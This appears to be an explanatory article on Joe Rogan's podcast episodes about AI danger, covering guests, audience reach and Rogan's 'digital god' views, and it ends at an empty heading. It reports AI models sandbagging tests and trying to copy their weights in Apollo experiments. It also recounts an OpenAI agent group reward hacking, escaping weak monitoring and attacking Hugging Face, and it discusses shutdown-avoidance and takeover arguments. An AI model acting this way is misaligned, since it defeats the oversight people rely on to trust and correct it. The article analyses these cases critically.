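# Joe Rogan on the dangers of advanced AI: his guests, his views and his audience

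## Who is Joe Rogan, and how many people hear him talk about AI?

Joe Rogan (born 1967) is an American comedian, a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), and the host of *The Joe Rogan Experience* (JRE), an interview podcast he started in December 2009. He dropped out of the University of Massachusetts Boston, took up stand-up comedy in 1988, acted in the sitcom *NewsRadio* and presented the stunt show *Fear Factor*. He has no technical training. His politics do not fit one party. He spoke warmly of Bernie Sanders in 2020 and endorsed Donald Trump in 2024. For about a decade he has asked guests what will happen to people once machines think for themselves. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* notes that he asks Elon Musk, academics and UFC fighters alike.

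### The format

In a typical episode, Rogan sits across a table from a guest, usually just one, and they talk without a script. Episodes typically last two to three hours, but range from one hour to more than five. Rogan prepares little, and his producer, Jamie Vernon, does most of the fact-checking by looking things up when Rogan asks.

The long interview format suits a technical subject in one way. The argument that people might lose control of a very capable machine has several steps, and a guest with three hours can go through all of them, answer a layman's objections and return to whatever the host missed. A television news segment is too short for that. The drawback is that Rogan often cannot tell a widely held view from the guest's own, and he rarely has an opposing expert on with the guest.

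Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Rogan that the people running AI companies are all on record as expecting a 20 to 30 percent chance that humanity dies. Gizmodo reported that Rogan agreed this was "pretty high" and moved on to Yampolskiy's own, much higher number. Someone who knew the field would have asked which people he meant, because published estimates vary widely and some prominent figures reject the danger outright. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, had been on the show seven months earlier. Rogan's audience hears both sides, but months apart, and neither guest has to answer the other.

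Critics also fault the format more broadly. In *Jimmy Carr & Joe Rogan*, an episode of their podcast, the academics Kavanagh and Browne (2026) described a three-hour JRE conversation as a medley of flattery and recycled pop science. CNN counted 32 false claims by Trump in his October 2024 interview and found that Rogan challenged none of them. After a row over his remarks on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, Rogan said that he was not a doctor or "a respected source of information".

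### Four terms and fifteen episodes

A few terms recur often in the AI episodes, and guests do not always explain them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Asked to plan a trip, an ordinary chatbot suggests flights, while an agent compares them, fills in the forms and pays. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. This includes cases where people depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.

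The table lists the main episodes on AI up to September 2026.

| Date | No. | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 1169 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | Musk's fears about AI, among much else |
| February 2019 | 1245 | Andrew Yang, presidential candidate | Automation and a universal basic income |
| September 2019 | 1350 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Superintelligence and the simulation argument |
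| October 2020 | 1558 | Tristan Harris, former Google design ethicist | Algorithms that compete for attention |
| October 2023 | 2044 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Where OpenAI's technology is heading |
| May 2024 | 2156 | Jeremie and Edouard Harris, AI security advisers | Advanced AI as a national-security risk |
| November 2024 | 2234 | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Washington's approach to regulating AI |
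| January 2025 | 2255 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | Content moderation and Meta's AI plans |
| 25 April 2025 | 2311 | Jeremie and Edouard Harris | Rivalry with China and security at AI labs |
| 3 July 2025 | 2345 | Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Whether anyone can control superintelligence |
| December 2025 | 2422 | Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | The race to build AI |
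| 5 May 2026 | 2494 | Chamath Palihapitiya, investor | Work and wealth in an age of AI |
| May 2026 | 2501 | Marc Andreessen | AI as an investor sees it |
| July 2026 | 2525 | Nick Bostrom | Humanity's future with superintelligence |
| September 2026 | 2551 | Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | The dangers of AI agents |

Eleven of the fifteen episodes date from October 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic. But AI is still a small part of the show. Rogan released about 200 numbered episodes between Yampolskiy's visit and Kokotajlo's, and only four of them are in the table.

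That count leaves out episodes that are mainly about other subjects but turn to AI along the way. In February 2026 Rogan talked to Evan Hafer, a former Green Beret who runs a coffee company, about roasting and archery. According to the notes to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026), they also discussed the risks of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligent AI. The Palihapitiya episode is a borderline case, since StationLM's *#2494* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives as much space to corporate taxes and attention-seeking as to AI. A listener who skipped every episode in the table would probably still hear Rogan discuss AI several times a year.

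### How many people listen

By November 2026 the show had about 21 million subscribers and 6.6 billion views on YouTube. It had 17.3 million followers on Spotify in December 2025, according to the *Joe Rogan Podcast Sponsors List* from Rephonic, a company that sells podcast data to advertisers. Adding the subscribers and followers together would overstate the audience, because many people follow the show on both platforms and a subscriber may not have listened for years.

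Surveys are a better guide. Edison Research, an American polling firm, interviews people who listened to or watched a podcast in the past week and ranks shows by how many of them each one reaches. JRE came first in the United States in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Edison's release in Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong quarter. Podnews' *The Top 25 Podcasts in the UK for Q3 2026* (2026) also puts it first in Britain. For the last quarter of 2025, Edison's American sample was 5,086 weekly podcast consumers aged 13 and over, according to Barrett Media's *The Joe Rogan Experience Earns Top Spot on Edison Research’s Top 50* (2026).

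Edison's ranking is based on average weekly consumption over the quarter, as Hill explains in *Nothing succeeds like success in latest top-50 podcasts (Edison Research)*, so it gives no separate figure for an episode about AI. It also leaves out anyone who does not follow podcasts weekly, including people who see Rogan only in short clips on social media.

The platforms' own charts mostly match Edison's data. In 2025 JRE was the top podcast on Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, the first time it had led all three. Accounts of Apple's 2026 year-end rankings conflict. *Joe Rogan Ousted From Top Spot on Podcast Chart* (Hartley, 2026) puts the show third, while *Joe Rogan Leads Apple Podcasts Top Shows of 2026* (Searight, 2026) puts it first. Either way, it remains one of the most popular podcasts in the world. Searight also reports that Rogan has extended his contract with Spotify.

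A Pew Research Center survey of American adults in March 2025 found that 57 percent had heard of Rogan's show and 12 percent, or around 30 million people, regularly got news from it. Among Republicans, 22 percent regularly got news from the show and 31 percent trusted it as a news source, compared with 2 percent and 3 percent of Democrats. A guest who warns about AI on the show therefore reaches far more Republicans than Democrats.

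Audience size also varies widely between episodes. On YouTube, Trump's interview passed 40 million views within a week, and a 2019 conversation with Bob Lazar, who says he worked on alien spacecraft, has more than 66 million. These episodes are outliers, so they are a poor guide to how many people hear an interview with an AI safety researcher.

### Whether listeners change their minds

Rogan needs an audience to influence opinion about AI, but the size of that audience does not show how much influence he has. Nobody appears to have published a survey or an experiment on whether JRE listeners think differently about AI after hearing an episode. View counts are not a substitute, because a view may come from someone who gave up after ten minutes or someone playing the episode a second time. People who choose to hear three hours on superintelligence are also likely to have been curious or worried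 already. And a listener who grew more anxious during 2025 was probably also using chatbots and reading the news, so the change in opinion alone would not show what caused it.

In a proper test, researchers would question the same people before and after an episode and compare them with similar people who had not heard it. Ideally, they would choose at random who listens, to avoid self-selection, and ask again some weeks later to see whether any change had lasted. Political scientists test campaign advertisements in much the same way.

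Evidence suggests that Rogan can move people to act on subjects other than AI. In 2023 the Cornell scholars Adam Szetela and Shiyu Ji published data on the book sales of JRE guests. Sales of one title by Graham Hancock, who writes about lost civilisations, rose by 519 percent within a week of an appearance on the show.

The case closest to AI is that of Andrew Yang, a little-known presidential candidate who argued that automation would destroy jobs and that the government should therefore pay every adult a basic income. His campaign received an average of 62 donations a day in the 30 days before Rogan interviewed him and about 2,150 a day in the 30 days after.

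That is a 35-fold jump, and Rogan clearly deserves credit for a large part of it. But it amounts to about 60,000 extra donations from an audience of millions, and other coverage of Yang was growing at the same time. Donors and book buyers are the listeners a guest impressed most, and the figures don't show what the rest concluded about automation, if anything. Rogan seems able to make an obscure person or idea well known within weeks, but it is unclear whether his audience then believes what it has heard about AI.

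### Cloned voices

Rogan has had closer personal experience of AI than most people who worry about it, because software can easily imitate him. Voice-cloning programs learn from recordings, and anyone can listen to thousands of hours of his clear speech for free.

In May 2019 the Toronto company Dessa released a synthetic version of Rogan's voice talking about a hockey team of chimpanzees. Rogan called the result "terrifyingly accurate" and said he had left so much material in public that he could only shrug. In April 2023 a fan's YouTube channel, *The Joe Rogan AI Experience*, published a fake full-length interview between Rogan and Sam Altman. ChatGPT wrote the script, and cloned voices performed it. The channel labelled the episode as artificial. Rogan wrote on Twitter, "This is going to get very slippery, kids". He interviewed the real Altman six months later.

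In early 2023, an advertisement circulated on TikTok that used a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person. It showed Rogan and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman recommending a pill for male libido, in a conversation that Huberman said had never happened. Imitating Rogan made commercial sense. According to Rephonic, he reads most of the show's advertisements himself, conversationally and often with a personal anecdote, so listeners are used to hearing him recommend supplements.

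### The Perplexity sponsorship

Rogan now advertises Perplexity, an AI chatbot that answers questions by searching the web and summarising what it finds. The listings beside Anghami's *#2311* show that by mid-2026 its advertisement, with a web address for Rogan's listeners, appeared in the notes of episodes unrelated to AI, including one about sunlight. Rogan also uses Perplexity during the show. When the musician John Mellencamp suggested that Abraham Lincoln had owned slaves, Rogan looked it up on Perplexity, and its answer correctly contradicted Mellencamp, according to Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Accidentally Put His AI Sponsor on the Spot*.

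The same article describes a less successful attempt. The British writer Andrew Doyle told Rogan that ChatGPT had repeatedly found a news story for him and then deleted it, even after responding that it would stop. The story was about a man who had avoided jail for assaulting a 13-year-old girl, and Doyle took the deletions for political censorship. Rogan doubted that Perplexity would do the same and proposed trying it. Vernon was not sure which article Doyle meant, and the conversation moved on to Musk's chatbot Grok without anyone running the test.

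By Doyle's account, ChatGPT malfunctioned. The checking on air failed, and Doyle's explanation went largely unexamined. A more mundane explanation is at least as plausible. AI companies run separate filters that remove text about the sexual abuse of children after a chatbot has produced it, and such a filter can catch a legitimate news report. That would also explain how ChatGPT could show the story and then take it back, which puzzled Rogan.

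The sponsorship gives Rogan a financial reason to speak well of one AI company, and it means he settles some factual disputes with an advertiser's product. It is weak evidence of how he views the larger danger, since a person can find a search tool useful and still fear more powerful systems, and Rogan has kept inviting guests who expect catastrophe. His own remarks are mixed. In September 2026 he voiced a "crazy hope" that AI would take over the work of government, according to *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (Scribner, 2026), and in the Kokotajlo episode that same month he said "I think we're in trouble".

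## What have his guests told him about the dangers of AI?

Rogan's guests were warning him about AI years before ChatGPT. Sam Harris, an author with a doctorate in neuroscience who visited the show repeatedly in the 2010s, makes the simplest case. (Four of Rogan's guests on AI are called Harris, and only the brothers Jeremie and Edouard are related.) Sam Harris's argument has three premises, which he also set out in a 2016 TED talk. The first is that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, so a machine can have it just as a brain can. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence helps with almost everything they want. The third is that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. If all three are true, machines will eventually far surpass people, however slow the progress, unless some catastrophe halts it. Harris compares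 people at that point to ants, which builders don't hate but will destroy to put up a house.

Sceptics at the time mostly replied that the danger was remote. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That reply is much less convincing now, and a better one is that Harris's premises show only that machines will become very capable. To conclude that nobody could control them, he also needs a premise about what they will pursue. Engineers design AI, whereas ants did not design humans. Rogan's later guests mostly disagree about whether engineers can design AI well enough.

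Elon Musk had more or less given up on slowing AI down when he appeared on the show in September 2018 (no. 1169). He told Rogan that he had spent years urging people to slow down and regulate AI, and that nobody had listened. Rogan said it sounded like a film in which the robots take over. Musk argued that rules come years after people have died, the public has protested and a committee has met, as happened with seat belts. He thought that would be too slow for AI. But seat-belt laws still saved lives when they came, because no single crash could kill everyone. Musk's pessimism therefore depends on the first serious AI accident being too big to recover from, which his critics dispute.

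In February 2025 (no. 2281), Musk put the chance of a good outcome at about 80 percent and of a bad one, possibly annihilation, at 20 percent. He didn't base those figures on a published model, and he had an obvious interest in a high chance of a good outcome because he was by then running his own AI company, xAI. Rogan does not seem to think a risk of about that size is small, judging by his reply to Yampolskiy's similar figure that July.

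Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to bring loss of control to public attention, spent most of his September 2019 visit (no. 1350) discussing his simulation argument instead. It holds that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to simulate minds like ours, almost none that could do so chooses to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Anyone who rejects the first two should therefore think they are probably simulated.

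Rogan resisted Bostrom's simulation argument at length. He argued that somebody has to live before the first simulation, and that it could be us. Bostrom answered that people in a simulation would feel just the same, so we should judge our odds by the proportion of people who are simulated. Rogan's objection was better than it sounded, since philosophers still argue about whether people should reason as if they were a random draw from all minds like theirs. But the exchange took up time that might have gone to superintelligence.

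Tristan Harris, the former Google design ethicist, brought the subject back to existing software in October 2020 (no. 1558). A recommendation algorithm chooses what to show each user next. Its designers want people to stay on the site, so they train it to predict what will hold attention. Outrage and envy hold attention well, so the algorithm can make users angry without anyone at the company intending it. Harris treats this as a first case of AI working against the people who use it, by exploiting their weaknesses long before it can match their strengths.

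The evidence supports about half of this. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the sites, so the algorithm had been holding their attention. But their political attitudes barely changed, which counts against the larger claim that the feed was polarising them, though three months may be too short to undo years of use.

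### The Harris brothers and the State Department report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the American government on AI security. In 2022 the State Department commissioned it to study the risks of advanced AI, and Gladstone published its report in March 2024. The brothers appeared on Rogan's show that May (episode 2156).

Their argument begins with scaling, which means making a neural network more capable by making it larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Average performance improves fairly smoothly with scale, so a company can predict roughly how much better its next model will be at guessing the next word of a text. The company is much worse at predicting which new skills will come with that improvement, so it can build something dangerous without knowing it.

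The report groups the dangers into weaponisation and loss of control. Weaponisation means people using the system to do harm, such as running cyberattacks or designing a pathogen. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. If that goal differs even slightly from what its makers intended, they may end up working against a capable opponent.

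The brothers also told Rogan about a behaviour that they said lab staff call "rant mode". According to them, when GPT-4 was asked to repeat a single word indefinitely, it would sometimes stop and write about its own suffering, and engineers had to train it not to. Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that the same kind of prompt could make ChatGPT output passages memorised from its training data. GPT-4 may have been drawing on the many stories about suffering machines on the internet, so the rants are not necessarily evidence of an inner life.

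Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power without a licence from a new agency. It also wanted the government to consider banning the release of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, with prison as a possible penalty. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was very unlikely to adopt the licensing rule. A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly, because better algorithms need less computing power to produce the same ability. Supporters of open models objected that a ban on releasing weights would leave the technology to a few large companies. Much of the report's testimony came from anonymous lab employees, so outsiders could not check it. The State Department said the report did not represent the government's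 views.

When the brothers returned on 25 April 2025 (no. 2311), Rogan began by asking what time it was on a doomsday clock for AI. They answered with figures from METR, a research organisation that times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 that length was about an hour, and it had been doubling every seven months since 2019, or every four months on the most recent data. Reaching tasks that take a working month would require between seven and eight more doublings, which would happen by 2027 at the faster rate and by 2029 at the slower one. A model that fails half the time is a long way from replacing a professional, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Even so, the figures were a better answer than a time on a clock, because anyone can check them later.

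Most of that episode was about China. The brothers had just finished a second report, on what it would take for the United States to build superintelligence securely. They argued that Chinese intelligence could probably steal the leading labs' most valuable work because the labs were so poorly protected, and that cheap sabotage could put a data centre worth billions out of action for months. Many of the parts in such data centres come from China, which makes both problems worse.

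Researchers with different priorities have since made the same point about theft. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board, thinks the labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he argues that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while its makers were still building it, and that the makers could then no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

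The main objection is to the remedy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would act against a secret American crash programme. It would have every reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and data centres of that size would be very hard to hide. On this view, tighter security at the labs is sensible, but a national race to superintelligence would invite the attacks that the brothers fear.

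### Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy told Rogan in July 2025 (episode 2345) that if nobody can control superintelligence, it makes no difference whether its builders are Chinese, Russian or American. He granted that better AI wins wars in the short term, so he could see why governments compete.

He came to this view gradually. In the transcript in Speak's *#2345*, he says that his doctorate, finished in 2008, was on keeping bots out of online casinos, and that he saw the bots getting better. By about 2012 he was working on AI safety and expected to help solve it. But he found that each part of the problem contained further problems, which he also judged unsolvable.

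Yampolskiy starts from a premise most programmers accept, that nobody can guarantee a complex piece of software is free of faults. Usually that's tolerable. If a thief exploits a fault and takes your card number, the bank sends a new card. But he thinks a superintelligence would allow no second chance. It would also act so often that even rare faults would soon turn up. A system that makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong will make about one mistake a minute. Making one system safe isn't enough either, because it will build a more capable successor, and the safeguard has to work on that system and every one after it.

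Rogan said it would take a superintelligence to design the controls for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy agreed that this was a catch-22, since people would need a friendly AI they could trust before it could help them make another.

Yampolskiy's argument is weakest where it moves from faults to catastrophe. A billion-to-one error is fatal only if nobody can catch or reverse it, and engineers design aircraft and power stations expecting parts to fail. Yampolskiy would answer that an intelligent adversary, unlike a worn bolt, looks for gaps in the safeguards. He told Rogan that people would be to a superintelligence what squirrels are to people, and that giving squirrels more acorns would not help them take charge. That is a serious answer, but it assumes that the system is an adversary, which good design is meant to prevent.

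Rogan said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy replied that we would not know, and that some people think it is already happening. He said such a system could wait instead of attacking, becoming more useful each year until people relied on it for their decisions and had given up control without ever voting on it. Rogan wondered whether such a system might already be sentient. Yampolskiy treated that as a separate question, because safety depends on how well the machine plans and solves problems, whether or not it feels anything.

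Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a model might hide what it can do. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, gave models an arithmetic test along with a document implying that a high score would lead their developers to remove that skill. Several did worse on purpose, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result shows that a model can hide an ability when it has a reason to, but Apollo designed the test to bring out this behaviour, so it does not show that models in ordinary use are secretly far smarter than they seem.

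Rogan himself told Yampolskiy, less accurately, that GPT-4 had started uploading itself to other servers when it learned that a new version would replace it. He was probably thinking of other tests in the same Apollo study, in which other models tried to copy what appeared to be their own weights. The servers were simulated and nothing escaped. Yampolskiy did not correct him, and replied only that researchers had predicted all of this decades earlier.

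Near the start of the conversation, Rogan had raised Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. Yampolskiy said that this was another way of saying that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Because the estimate has no time limit, it is compatible with a fairly low risk this decade. If the chance of disaster were a constant 1 percent a year, the total would be 63 percent after a century and would pass 99.9 percent after about 690 years. But the total gets that high only if the yearly risk stays up. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, because people learn or the systems improve, the total never reaches 20 percent. Yampolskiy's estimate therefore amounts to a prediction that safety research will never get ahead of the danger.

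Other researchers reject that prediction, including some who are very worried. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that building AI as fast as possible would mean roughly even odds of a takeover. He also put the chance that misaligned AI would kill, enslave or otherwise ruin the lives of ordinary people within a year at perhaps 20 percent. These numbers are alarming, but they leave a lot of room for people to act. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that he hopes AI systems will work out the solution along the way. Yampolskiy had dismissed that hope on Rogan's show as one of the labs' "insane answers". So they disagree about whether people can trust a moderately capable AI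 to help make a more capable one safe.

Rogan also told Yampolskiy that Marc Andreessen and many other sceptics had called such warnings fearmongering about a worst case. Yampolskiy accepted that he was describing the worst case, and said that cryptographers judge systems the same way. He then told Rogan that surveys of machine-learning experts put the chance of doom at 30 percent. The largest such survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a much lower figure. It covered 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

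In September 2026 Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which follows from his argument that the problem has no solution. A pause would give researchers time to work on a problem that was merely hard, but it would only postpone the disaster if the problem can't be solved.

### Bostrom's return

Bostrom came back in July 2026 (no. 2525), and this time superintelligence was the main subject. His interests had widened since 2019. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asked what people would do with their lives if machines could do everything better, a problem that arises only if the technology goes well. Earlier in 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had also argued that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. He reasoned that everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligence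 might cure ageing, so for them even a large risk can be worth taking. He often favours building the system quickly, then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

This is nearly the opposite of Yampolskiy's advice, and it depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom's calculation covers people who are already alive. Anyone who also values the generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much longer delay, because a few more decades of ordinary deaths are a small loss compared with the whole human future.

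### Kokotajlo and the Hugging Face incident

Daniel Kokotajlo came on the show in September 2026 (no. 2551). He runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of their training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo told Rogan that this had led him to get in touch, because too few people understood how strange things had become.

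Rogan asked how nobody had been watching. In ИноСМИ's *Можем все погибнуть* (2026), a Russian translation of part of the conversation, Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI had between a hundred thousand and a million agents running internally at any moment, and only a few thousand employees, who could not read everything the agents produced. The company uses other AI systems to monitor its agents, but the monitoring of this group was weak. Rogan asked whether OpenAI had failed to foresee the problem or had been careless. Kokotajlo leaned towards carelessness, since there had been plenty of warning signs that year.

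Kokotajlo's deeper explanation was that companies say they want honest and harmless models, but training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and sometimes dishonest or reckless behaviour earns it. He said that many of the exercises these agents faced were faulty and had no legitimate solution, so the agents could score well only by cheating. When Rogan asked whether OpenAI had done that deliberately, Kokotajlo said no. He explained that the companies are in such a hurry to beat one another that they have AI agents build the exercises for other agents, and checking the quality is a low priority. Rogan asked whether he felt like the man at the start of *The Terminator* whom nobody listens to. Kokotajlo said he did, and that he knew people whose jobs reminded him of the gamekeeper in *Jurassic Park*.

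If he is right about the cause, some of the problem looks fixable, because a company can throw out broken exercises and watch its agents more closely. Patel writes that Christiano agrees better scoring will help for the next few generations of models but doesn't expect it to be enough for superintelligence. Competitive pressure also makes companies less likely to make even the easy fixes.

People also dispute how much the incident proves. Patel retold it in a viral essay as the rise and fall of three "civilizations" of bots, and critics accused him of fanciful speculation, according to *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* (Wright, 2026). AI industry veteran Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the pessimists are mistaken even after that year's incidents with rogue agents. By Kokotajlo's own account,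 the agents were trying to get a better score and need not have wanted power or freedom. The event is therefore weak evidence that AI wants to take over, but stronger evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, which is worrying whatever those systems are trying to do.

The most useful challenge to Kokotajlo came from the researcher Ege Erdil in a debate that November. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50 percent before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly treat people well, but both thought that even a 20 percent chance called for a serious plan.

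On Rogan's show, Kokotajlo called for transparency from AI companies and an international agreement. His group developed a version of this in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes as a way to delay superintelligence. The United States and China would agree to prevent any sudden explosion in AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. They would publish what happens in the data centres that train the most advanced models, including the training methods, so that they could check on each other and outside scientists could spot dangerous practices. If the deal collapsed, a large part of the new computing power would be destroyed.

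Kokotajlo wants the United States and China to publish their methods, whereas the Harris brothers had told Rogan in 2025 that they wanted to keep American methods away from China. Secrecy protects a lead, which is valuable if the United States can use it to build a safe system first. If neither country yet knows how to build one, it is better to give up the lead by publishing, because that makes the race slower and more visible.

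Later that month, Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble" (West, 2026, *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*). He said people shrug because the agents are only breaking into websites, and asked what happens when they take over the power grid.

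## What does Rogan himself believe about where AI is heading?

Rogan thinks humans exist to create a digital form of life that will succeed them, much as a caterpillar builds a cocoon without knowing why. He held this view long before he heard of AI agents breaking into websites, and it comes up even with guests who have nothing to do with computing. It may be why he can sound terrified of AI in one episode and close to reverent in another.

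### The caterpillar and the cocoon

Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan* describes a 2026 conversation in which Rogan explained his view in full to the biological anthropologist Michael P. Masters. Rogan argued that "materialism ensures technological innovation" because people always want a newer phone, a faster car and a bigger house, and they pay whoever can make them. If innovation never stops, he reasoned, it will eventually produce an AI that can improve itself, and people will lose control of progress. The result would be so far beyond them that Rogan calls it a god. "I think that's our task… to create artificial God now," he told Masters.

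He had said much the same to the political commentator Tucker Carlson in April 2024 (no. 2138). All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns* quotes him calling biological intelligence "essentially a caterpillar" whose cocoon will give birth to "artificial life, digital life" sooner than most people want to admit. In 2026, according to Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan on AI*, he told Bob Lazar, who says he worked on alien spacecraft, that "we're making a digital god". He said that a sentient AI running for a thousand years with unlimited computing power could harness the power of the universe, and that "maybe we make God".

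The idea is older than the podcast. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler told readers of a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors, and recommended destroying every machine. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed, so Musk's image is bleaker than Rogan's, in which the caterpillar becomes something else. Musk talked about the same fear on Rogan's show in September 2018, though TimesLIVE complained in *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) that the marijuana he smoked there got all the attention.

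In December 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave Rogan a good example of how consumer spending could lead to superintelligence. According to TechSpot, Huang described how Nvidia's graphics chips began as affordable parts for video games and became the very expensive chips behind today's most advanced AI. People who wanted better-looking games paid for much of the early development.

A law of history is much harder to establish. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time tools changed too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Fast innovation needs markets, science and cheap energy as well as desire. People also pass up technologies they could have. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Neither example closely matches AI, which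 offers far more profit and military power. The trend makes very capable AI likely, but it doesn't determine when people will build it, who will build it or how carefully.

Rogan partly concedes this. He and Masters wondered whether other civilisations had seen where their technology was heading and deliberately avoided that outcome. If any of them could do that, humans presumably could too.

Rogan exaggerates the evidence that AI already improves itself, though his claim has some basis. He told Lazar that "ChatGPT-5 is essentially made by ChatGPT-4". Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan Says AI Could Make Humans Obsolete* reports that he said in the Evan Hafer episode that ChatGPT had made a better version of itself. Shortform's *#2453* dates that episode to 12 February 2026. OpenAI had announced that month that its staff used early versions of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to find errors in that model's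 own training. This helped engineers work faster, but people still chose what to build, supplied the chips and decided when to stop. Rogan's argument requires a model that can build its successor without them.

The caterpillar comparison is also more comforting than it should be, because a caterpillar and its butterfly are the same animal. In the version Rogan gave Carlson, the cocoon produces a new life form, and he left it unclear what happens to the caterpillar. He told Masters that "we're turning into some sort of a butterfly", so people survive in that version, but they may not in the one he gave Carlson. If AI replaces people, a better comparison is a cabbage caterpillar in which a parasitic wasp has laid its eggs. After the larvae eat their way out, the dying caterpillar spins silk over their cocoons and guards them.

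### Whether inevitable means good

Something inevitable can still be worth delaying, which is why people pay doctors to postpone death. Carlson made roughly this objection in 2024. He accepted that AI might escape human control, and concluded that "we should strangle it in its crib". He asked why people shouldn't blow up the data centres if Rogan was right about the threat. He also said that a machine could not be a god, however clever it became, because people had made it.

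Rogan had told Carlson that only humans think humans are important. In *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*, Peter Biles, an editor at Mind Matters News, asked why anyone would want AI to be the next step in evolution. His publisher exists partly to defend the idea that humans are exceptional, so he was likely to object, but Rogan's remark doesn't answer his question. If humans have no cosmic importance, neither does digital life. Some philosophers would welcome a successor with richer experiences than ours, but they would first have to show that it had any experiences at all.

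In late 2025 a clip circulated in which Rogan suggested that Jesus could return as an AI. He reasoned that Jesus was born of a virgin, "and what is more virgin than a computer?" He imagined an AI that reads minds, loves people and does not care if they kill it. His guests Jeremie and Edouard Harris had warned him of nearly the opposite, that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

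The writer Mark O'Connell criticised the clip in *You don't think Jesus Christ could return as AI?*, published in The Irish Times. He found it ludicrous but revealing, because technologists have talked about AI in religious terms for years. His best point is that a messiah of this kind would belong to a large corporation, which he called "the market made god". Rogan's talk of an artificial god leaves out the company that trains it, sells access to it and can change its behaviour.

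O'Connell is less convincing when he says superintelligence is hardly more plausible than the second coming. He defines it as fully sentient, but a superintelligence need not be sentient. Systems well short of superintelligence can also be dangerous, as OpenAI's agents were at Hugging Face the following summer.

Rogan's view is closer to fatalism, with some awe mixed in, than to confidence that the outcome will be good. He told Masters that people might be building "a prison of our own design". Scribner reports that in September 2026 he told the physicist Carlo Rovelli that AI taking over the world would be horrifying, though he also hoped it might govern. A listener who shares his fatalism and thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to support anyone trying to slow it down.

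### The race with China

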